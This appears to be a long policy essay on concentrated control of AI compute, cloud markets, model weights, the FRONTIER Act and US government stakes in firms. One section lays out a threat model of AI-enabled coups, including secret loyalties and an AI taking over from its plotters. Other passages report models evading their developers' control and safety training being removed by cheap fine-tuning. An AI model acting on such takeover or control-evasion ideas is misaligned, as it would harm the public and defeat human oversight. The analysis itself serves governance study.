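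When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $135 billion at the time, roughly ten times what it had invested. Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

The OpenAI Foundation still appoints the board, so Microsoft's influence comes mostly from contracts. A rule modeled on the Federal Reserve's test for control of a bank would cover much of the influence that a rule based only on voting rights would miss. Requiring Microsoft to sell its shares would take away its part of OpenAI's profits but could leave the cloud contract and the rights to the models in place.

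### American cases against Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

The government has won its most important case against Google, though it concerned search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand about the stakes in March 2025.

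That September, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI companies had become serious challengers to Google. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed. In a separate case, another judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized markets for advertising software, and the government asked her to order the sale of Google's ad exchange.

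The FTC opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI business in late 2024. The Justice Department looked into complaints that Nvidia penalized customers who bought other companies' chips. Neither agency had sued by the end of 2025. The Google search case took almost five years to go from complaint to remedy, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone.

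### British and European rules for the cloud

Britain and the European Union can also set duties for a powerful technology company in advance, without proving that it has broken competition law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for almost two years before reporting in July 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had up to 40% of British customers' cloud spending, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Customers found it hard to switch providers because providers charged "egress fees" for moving data out and their services worked poorly together.

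The CMA also found a pricing problem similar to the squeeze described above. Microsoft charged AWS and Google far more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud, Azure, which made that software more expensive to run on competing clouds.

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status," which would let it impose binding duties on them. In March 2026 its board chose a softer approach for the cloud. AWS and Microsoft promised to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a British customer switches providers, to charge less for moving data between clouds, and to build direct connections to each other and to Google's cloud. Tech Policy Press noted that these commitments are not binding. According to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), the CMA said on October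 16 that both companies could do more and that it might still open a full investigation.

The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, a category that includes Windows, office programs and databases, because it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's software prices. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA is also examining whether other AI companies can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A final decision is due by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

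The EU went further on December 8, 2026, when it named AWS and Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that sets standing duties for the largest platforms. The two have six months to comply, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that they must make data easier to move and let customers switch between software services on their clouds. The Act also bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them, which addresses one of the FTC staff's worries.

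These duties will help customers who want to leave a cloud provider, but they do not guarantee new customers access to chips. The Act requires fair and equal terms of access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but that clause does not mention the cloud. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud computing, and could propose changes.

### Separation and equal access, layer by layer

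Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to regulate AI much as they have regulated railroads and telephone networks, with rules that apply before anyone proves harm. They divide the industry into layers, each of which depends on the ones below it, and suggest different tools for each:

| Layer | Who holds power | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing, ASML in the most advanced machines | Subsidies that favor new suppliers, and equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
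| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Separation from models and applications, equal access at published prices, easier switching, and a public cloud |
| Models | A few developers with large stores of data and computing | Equal access to data and models, shared technical interfaces, and public datasets |
| Applications | Many companies, some owned by firms in lower layers | Mostly protection from discrimination by those firms |

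Structural separation would have the largest effect on control. If Congress barred cloud companies from developing models, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its AI lab. Narechania and Sitaraman argue such a ban is easier to enforce than a duty to treat competitors fairly, because a regulator only has to check what businesses a company is in. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 AI bill also contains a separation clause.

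Their main precedent, the Hepburn Act of 1906, had a loophole. The act barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that they could not favor their own coal over coal from other mines. But in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. An AI law with the same loophole might make Microsoft close its own lab but let it keep its 27% stake in OpenAI.

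The law would also have to define a cloud company. If it covered only companies that rent computing power to others, Google could comply by closing its cloud and using all five million H100-equivalents itself. Rival labs would then have fewer places to rent chips, and Google DeepMind would have more of them. Meta could also keep a large private fleet. Separation protects cloud customers, but only a cap on holdings would limit companies that use all their chips themselves.

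*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns some of these ideas into sample legislation for Congress. Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, so the paper is better read as a next step than as independent support. The legislation would require separation, neutral treatment of customers and easier movement of data, and would designate the cloud as critical infrastructure. It would also restrict ownership by foreign adversaries and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Those identity checks could supply the register of large users that a domestic cap on compute would need.

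By Ramzanali's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market. This is similar to the combined shares of the three largest US airlines (63%) and the three largest broadband companies (68%) in their markets, so concentration alone does not set the cloud apart. Cloud companies' conflicts of interest are a better argument for regulating them. A cloud company may be an AI lab's supplier, investor, customer and competitor at the same time, and its private discounts make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it treats labs equally.

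### Sharing scarce chips

Equal access would be hardest to enforce when there are too few chips. Suppose a cloud company receives 100,000 new ones. Its own lab wants 80,000, a rival lab wants 60,000 and other customers want 20,000, for a total of 160,000. The result depends on how the rule treats the owner's lab:

| Rule | Owner's lab | Rival lab | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's lab goes first; the others share what is left | 80,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
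| Everyone gets the same fraction of its request | 50,000 | 37,500 | 12,500 |
| The same, after the rival doubles its request | 36,364 | 54,545 | 9,091 |

If equal treatment applied only to outside customers, the owner could obey the rule and still leave its rival with a quarter of what it asked for. In a similar case, the Illinois Central Railroad did not count the cars it sent to collect fuel for its own engines when it divided scarce coal cars among mines, so the mines that supplied this fuel got more than their share. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered it to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. An equal-access rule for AI would also have to count the chips that the owner uses itself, including any it had moved to a separate subsidiary.

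The last row shows that dividing chips according to labs' requests rewards exaggeration. A regulator could charge every lab for all the chips it requests, but the owner's lab would be paying its own parent company. The regulator could instead divide chips according to past use, but that would help the present leaders stay ahead. Railroads could divide cars among coal mines according to how much each mine was able to produce, but a lab's capacity to use chips is harder to measure because a lab can nearly always think of another experiment to run.

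Charging everyone the same price has a similar weakness. Suppose a chip costs its owner $2 an hour to run and the posted price is $6. A rival lab pays the $6 to a competitor, while the owner's lab pays it to its own parent. In principle, the parent still gives up $6 when its own lab uses the chip, because it could have rented the chip to someone else. If the parent cares only about rental income, equal prices put the two labs on an equal footing. But if it expects to gain more than $6 from slowing down the rival, it will give up the rent. An auction would have the same flaw, because the owner's lab could outbid anyone and its payment would stay in the group.

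A regulator might therefore have to set the price as well, and would then face the problems with rate-of-return pricing that electricity commissions ran into. It would also need to check what the rival received, because a lab that got 37,500 chips three months late, or scattered over ten sites with slow connections, could not train the same model as one that got them on time in a single building. The cloud company's sales staff would have to keep the rival's order from their colleagues in the company's own AI lab, because it would reveal when the rival planned to train its next model and how large that model might be.

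A sharing rule could also reduce the supply of chips. An owner that expects to keep only half of its chips for its own lab may buy fewer, or it may buy more so that enough remain after it serves everyone else. Separating clouds from AI labs avoids most of these disputes because the cloud has no lab of its own to favor. It might still favor a large customer, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine the two rules.

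### How large public compute is

A government can also provide computing power directly. A public cloud would give researchers and small companies an alternative to private providers, and might restrain private prices if it were large enough. Existing plans are small compared with private companies' computing capacity.

In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and software. Meta spent about that much on capital projects every two weeks in 2025. The NAIRR pilot, which began in January 2024, relies partly on computing donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that if the government simply buys cloud services for researchers, NAIRR could strengthen the companies it is supposed to offer an alternative to.

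California's CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, is at an earlier stage. A law signed in September 2025 requires a group of experts to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027. The law provided no money for chips, and even the experts' work depends on later funding.

The EU's planned "gigafactories" are much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip is equivalent to 2 to 2.5 H100s, one site would have 200,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Matching what Google alone owned at the end of 2025 would take 20 to 25 sites, and the EU plans fewer than ten. Private companies will operate and partly own them, so unlike a state laboratory, they will not be fully public.

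Still, a public fleet can be useful even if it is smaller than Google's. At the training speed assumed earlier, one gigafactory could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, enough to train a large model or to test a company's safety claims independently. But it would have far too little capacity to serve hundreds of millions of users, so it would depend on private clouds if its model became popular.

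### Entry, scale and the risk of protecting incumbents

Opponents of these rules can point to extensive competition. OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies when they overtook much larger ones. CoreWeave has become an important cloud provider for AI, and in 2026 SpaceX began renting out whole data centers. OpenAI now buys from several clouds, and in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The price users pay for the same performance also falls sharply each year.

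This is strong evidence against a monopoly in AI models. It is weaker evidence about compute, because the hyperscalers' share has grown even as new companies entered. Prices can also fall because costs fall. If a service costs $10 to provide and sells for $12, and a year later costs $1 and sells for $3, customers pay 75% less, but the seller's markup over cost has grown from 20% to 200%.

Another objection is that large, integrated companies work better. Google designs its chips and models together, and separation would split that work between companies. The FTC study suggests that contracts can replace some of this integration, since the partnerships included plans for cloud companies and independent labs to develop chips jointly. But a strict equal-access rule might forbid the special treatment that makes such projects worthwhile. It might also end the discounts that helped OpenAI and Anthropic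 challenge Google, which owns its chips. A legislature could preserve these discounts by letting cloud companies offer them to independent labs while forbidding the companies to favor their own labs.

The most serious historical warning is that regulation can protect the companies it covers, as it did with AT&T and the railroads. Congress could protect today's cloud companies in the same way by guaranteeing them a return on their data centers or requiring every newcomer to get a license. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting carries the same danger, because companies grow more able to block regulation as they grow richer.

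Most of this danger comes from supervised prices and exclusive territories, and a ban on egress fees or on owning both a cloud company and an AI lab requires neither. Such rules can also apply only to companies above a certain size, as the Digital Markets Act's do, which spares new cloud companies the work of complying.

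## 2023–2026: Who may hold, run and release model weights

Antitrust and utility rules protect a company's customers and competitors from unfair treatment. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff may have neither. Its chips and data centers are hard to hide, but the model is only a file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

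### Why an unsold model produces no income

Suppose a company's model does research that would cost $2 billion to buy from outside experts. The company would report $2 billion of revenue if it did this work for a client at that price, but it reports none when it does the work for itself. Economists call this kind of benefit imputed income, and tax systems mostly don't tax it, just as they don't tax the value of repairing your own roof. The company owes tax only if it later earns a profit from the research.

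Some uses of a model may never lead to a sale. Its owner could use it to write better training code for the next model, or to find an unknown flaw in common software that gives access to other people's computers.

This second ability changed American policy in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes Mythos's cyber capabilities as unprecedented and notes that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing such national security concerns. That summer, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity breaches that their models had caused, according to CFO Dive.

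### How exclusive access could lead to a seizure of power

People who attempt a coup usually need help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves, which is the danger that limits on weights could address most directly. That last argument has four steps:

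1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.
2. A few people in one company or government have exclusive access to it.
3. They set huge numbers of copies to work on these tasks, without colleagues who might object or warn others.
4. They use the results to gain more power, until they can overcome anyone who would stop them.

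The weakest assumption is that the group's lead would last long enough. Suppose one lab is six months ahead, and its model then makes its own research five times as fast. Over the next six months, it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If its rivals don't speed up, they make six, and the lead grows to 30 months' worth. But if the rivals' slightly older models make them four times as fast, they make 24, and the lead grows only to 12. The argument therefore depends on one group getting a speedup that nobody else can match. The group would also need time to turn its lead into physical power, because other people still run the armies, factories and power stations.

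One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem, which is that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since they could not easily have humans check it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take over. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could still try.

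Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their strongest systems with several independent parties, audit those systems for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse. Sharing directly addresses the weak assumption, because a company's lead is no longer exclusive once others can use its systems.

### Who gains control under each limit

Every proposal to limit exclusive control of weights gives some power or information to someone else:

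| Limit | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Open release of the weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model |
| Compulsory access for rivals | Competing companies |
| Access for outside researchers | Evaluators, who gain information but not control |
| Disclosure and limits on internal use | A regulator |
| Approval by several parties | Any group of approvers large enough to block a use |
| State custody | The government of the day |

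**Access for rivals.** The 1956 decree that made AT&T license its patents is a precedent for compulsory access, but sharing a model is harder, because its owner must choose between handing over the weights and letting others send requests to the owner's computers. In the second case, the owner can see what rivals ask, slow down their requests or cut them off. Handing over the weights removes that power but increases the risk of theft. If each company that holds a copy has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the risk with ten holders is:

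**1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%**

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill in Congress, would let licensed evaluators see the records and systems of the largest developers. The evaluators would report at least every six months, including on models that a company uses only internally. A wider group of large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months.

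These duties exempt developers with little revenue, however much they spend. A developer counts as "very large," and so must hire an evaluator, only if it and its affiliates have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and had revenue of more than $5 billion over the previous three years. The requirement for quarterly summaries applies only to developers with at least $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue. An independent lab could therefore spend $20 billion on a model, sell nothing and be exempt from both duties. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue tests.

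The bill also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must name only those with 50% or more. If "interest" means a share of the equity, Meta would not have to name Zuckerberg.

**Approval by several parties.** A company could encrypt its weights and divide the key among five people so that any three could unlock them together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Let the secret key be *s*, choose random numbers *a* and *b*, and give person number *x* the value of

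**f(x) = s + ax + bx²**

If *s* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the first three people receive 10, 15 and 22. Together they can recover the key, because 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two people cannot, because infinitely many curves of this kind pass through two points. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides even partial clues.)

Suppose each person has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous use. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three of the five approve is about 0.9%. But if one executive can dismiss all five, they may all do what the executive wants, and the risk could be as high as with a single approver. The key controls only whether the model runs. Someone still has to check what the running model does, and an insider might copy the unlocked weights unless the hardware prevents it.

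**State custody.** In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. A government could similarly keep the weights of the most capable models in its own facilities and let companies use them under supervision. This would stop a company's leaders from having exclusive access, but it would create the same danger in government. A head of state already commands an army and police, which a company would first have to acquire or overcome. State custody would therefore need limits, such as requiring approval from people the head of state cannot dismiss.

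Communities could also govern weights in common, an option that Garrido-Merchán (2026) examines in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained an openly licensed language model using a public grant of supercomputer time. But to train a model as strong as those of the leading labs, a community would need comparable computing power, which it would have to get from a government or from one of the companies it hoped not to depend on.

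### Decisions about access in 2026

Companies already choose who may use their strongest models. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to Anthropic to use Mythos.

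There are good reasons to keep a tool for breaking into computers from the general public. Still, Anthropic, a private company, decides which banks and hospitals get the best defenses, and a hospital it turned away would have no regulator to appeal to.

In June 2026 the US government began to make some of these decisions itself. The first US export controls applied to an AI model made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable worldwide for most of that month, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* in Tom's Hardware. Access returned at the start of July.

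On June 26, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It would at first give access only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

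OpenAI's cooperation was nominally voluntary, since an executive order had asked certain AI companies to submit new models for government review but did not require it. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval, and OpenAI had just seen what export controls had done to Anthropic. A government can evidently influence who uses a model without owning any of the company or having a law written for the purpose. Informal pressure can work quickly, but in this case there was no published standard for approving customers and no clear way for a rejected customer to appeal.

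### Two bills on blocking a model

The FRONTIER Act would give the government a formal power to stop a model. A bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress that autumn, and Politico published it on October 16. The two proposals use almost the same thresholds for harm but differ on who has to be convinced:

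| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Harm that must be at risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How soon | Imminent | Imminent |
| Court's role | Reviews a final order after the Secretary issues it | Decides before the government can block anything |
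| Independent evaluators | Need a license | Need only register |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. If the Secretary serves one on March 1, the company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order expires by April 15 unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Courts generally cannot intervene until there is a final order, and they may overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

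An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and could be limited to certain users or purposes. This is the only part of the bill that could directly stop a company from using a model it had never sold. It applies to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism from the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the draft would make a dangerous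 model much harder to block, and from Bullock, who warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic called the clause that overrides some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The critics are right that Anthropic's approach could be slow. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, but the government must first gather enough evidence to persuade the judge, and much of that evidence may be inside the company. The approach does, however, protect companies from coercion. Under the FRONTIER Act, one official could suspend a company's main product for up to 45 days before any court could generally review the decision. A company that earns $100 million a day from the product would lose up to $4.5 billion in revenue, so a Secretary could use the threat of suspension to get concessions unrelated to safety. Congress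 could reduce the risks of both delay and coercion by letting an order take effect at once but requiring a judge to confirm it within a week.

Neither proposal would do much about the concentration of power. The FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons that is not publicly available, models that evade control, and attacks or crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An owner who closely supervised a model while using it to plan a political takeover or manipulate voters could fall outside all three categories. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not limit a government that gained exclusive access by legal means.

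In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a weaker check that would require a government center called CAISI to evaluate each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a release under the plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The review's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every new model on time.

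LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senate negotiators had drafted their own bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

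### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the article, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

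This option would prevent strangers from misusing the model, because they could not reach it. But if the company kept using it for research, its leaders would have the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, and outsiders might not know how large the company's lead had become. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That summer's breaches suggest that a model could evade its developer's control from inside the company.

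A company that considers a model too dangerous to release could also stop using it internally, except in tests to make it safer. A regulator could require this by applying the same safety standard to internal use as to public release. Outside evaluators would need to see how many chips were running the model and for what purpose, since a company could easily describe its ordinary research as safety testing.

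### What open release can and cannot spread

Open release is the simplest way to end exclusive control of a model. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them without permission. The developer can no longer shut out a competitor, raise the price or read other people's requests.

Openly releasing a model's weights does not give people the chips they need to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice perhaps 16. At 16 chips per copy, a lab with 1.6 million H100s could run 100,000 copies of the model, while a university with 160 could run ten. Each copy can handle many requests at once, but the lab can still do ten thousand times as much work as the university.

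*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) shows how unevenly AI computing capacity is spread. One study it cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters. For countries without such clusters, a smaller open model that runs on ordinary servers may be the only alternative to sending data to a foreign company. Running one gives them some independence, though they still rely on whoever trains the next model.

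The same freedom makes misuse easier. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, may be able to weaken its safety training. Researchers whom Gomes cites did this to an open model and to a closed OpenAI model, for which as few as ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough. Closed models are therefore not necessarily safe, but the company that runs one can inspect customers' training examples, suspend an account and repair the weakness for everyone. It cannot do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted in concert with them, but it could not recall weights that strangers had downloaded abroad.

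Gomes also argues that restrictions push people toward hidden or foreign systems that nobody can audit. Chip smuggling partly supports this, but his other evidence is weaker. For example, he cites a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Breaking a workplace rule is little guide to what people would do if governments restricted open weights. He proposes building checks into the chips that run open models, but older chips without them would remain in use for years.

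The closer open models are to closed ones, the more power open release takes from the leading companies. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind the best public American ones. That gap is small enough to limit what companies can charge for older models and to give many users an alternative if a company cuts them off.

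Open models lag further behind companies' internal models than behind their released ones. If a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open models take another three months to match it, the company has had a nine-month lead over them. A company that never releases the model could keep its lead longer, since competitors could not study the model or train their own on its answers.

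A legislature could require companies to publish the weights of each model a year after they first use it, much as patents expire. If open models had already caught up by then, the rule would add little danger but also take little power from the company. It would matter most for a model that nobody else had matched after a year, but a mistaken release would also do the most harm then. For such a model, supervised access for several independent organizations would be safer. They would have less independence than open release would give them, but a regulator could withdraw access if the model proved more dangerous than expected.

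## 2025–2026: Government shareholdings agreed company by company

A government can own shares in AI companies as well as regulate them. Since June 2025 the Trump administration has acquired stakes in about forty companies, including chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing firms, and has negotiated with each one separately. It has also discussed a stake in OpenAI. The control and profit the government gets vary widely between deals. It got vetoes but no profit at US Steel, and a large profit but hardly any control at Intel.

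### A veto that names the president

The Biden administration had blocked Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying US Steel. Trump let the purchase go ahead in June 2025 on condition that the government receive a golden share. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global said the share probably carries no claim on profits. The share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

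The government's vetoes are in Article VI of US Steel's charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces. While Donald J. Trump is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. Anything the company does without that consent has no legal force. The list is long:

| Decision that needs consent | Until |
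|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | June 18, 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 18, 2035 |
| Reducing or delaying promised investments | No end date |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Making a large purchase of an American competitor, or of a competitor of its suppliers | No end date |
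| Selling steel, on average over six months, for less than 85% of a market index | No end date |
| Ignoring the two departments' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Making major changes to where it gets its steel and raw materials | No end date |
| Amending the charter | No end date |

These powers go much further than Britain's veto over the sale of Rolls-Royce's reactor business. US Steel now needs permission to cut certain investments it promised, so the government can use the golden share to hold the company to that spending. The pricing rule is also unusual because it sets a minimum price, whereas Illinois once capped what grain elevators could charge. The minimum protects other steelmakers from a price war at their customers' expense.

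Article VI neither lists the grounds on which the president may refuse consent nor sets a deadline for an answer, unlike the rules for the Belgian golden shares that the European Court of Justice upheld. Techdirt objected most strongly to the naming of one politician. In reviews of foreign takeovers, such powers normally belong to government agencies, which have their own expertise and outlast any president.

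### How a threat kept Granite City open

The government used its leverage within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the company's chief executive, and the company then dropped the plan (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). The White House confirmed to Transport Topics (2025) that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority."

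Trump therefore never had to refuse consent formally. The charter allows "temporary idling," so US Steel might have argued that it didn't need permission, but it backed down before anyone tested that argument. The company and its Japanese owner, not the government, pay to keep the plant running, so a veto like this is tempting to use whenever jobs are at stake in a politically important place. But the protection for Granite City ends in June 2027, and the company could then close the plant without consent.

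On November 20, 2025, Trump used the golden share again. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), he delegated his consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, to the board. Shapiro may be independent of US Steel's management, but he works for the government that holds the veto.

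If a golden share in an AI company followed the US Steel model, one elected politician would hold the vetoes and could make requests of the company by phone, leaving little public record of them.

### Intel: a tenth of the shares and little say

Two months after the US Steel deal, the government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for about $8.9 billion. It had already promised Intel this money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the terms:

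| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants, paid early | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, a program for secure chips | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow until the government pays. If the government never pays the rest, it still gets half of the remaining shares for free.

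The government has no seat on Intel's board. It must vote its shares for the board's candidates and proposals, and against any that the board doesn't support. It may vote freely only in certain cases, mainly when a proposal would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

These terms make Intel's existing leaders safer. Suppose every shareholder votes and a group of investors wants to overturn one of the board's decisions. With 9.9% of the votes committed to the board, the group needs more than half of all votes from the other 90.1%:

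**50 / 90.1 = 55.5%**

Without the government's stake, it would need just over 50%. So the stake makes it harder for anyone to overrule the company's directors, even though it looks like public control.

The deal gives the government some influence over Intel's structure through warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At a market price of $95, the government would gain about $18 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel may still sell the foundry, but the warrants strongly discourage it from doing so.

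The stake's value reached $61 billion before a fall in the market brought it down to about $41 billion in late October 2026, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The government still had a paper gain of about $32 billion.

In exchange for its shares in Intel, the government released the company from most of its obligations under the original grant agreement. It also gave up the right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in profits from it, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) concluded that the government had exchanged a commitment to build factories for shares. He thought this probably complied with the letter of the CHIPS Act but seemed contrary to its spirit.

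Critics on the left object instead that the public put a great deal of money into Intel and got no say in what it does. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls this "ownership without governance." The criticism is accurate, but fixing the problem by letting the government vote its shares freely would give whichever politicians were in power more influence over Intel.

### From one stake to forty

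The number of companies in which the US government holds stakes grew quickly in 2026. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) counted 12 in February. *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies*, from the newsletter Moe On Margin (2026), counted 26 by the end of May, including nine quantum-computing firms added in a single week. The total was 40 on November 19, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), and 41 on December 1, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, estimates that the deals involve about $30 billion.

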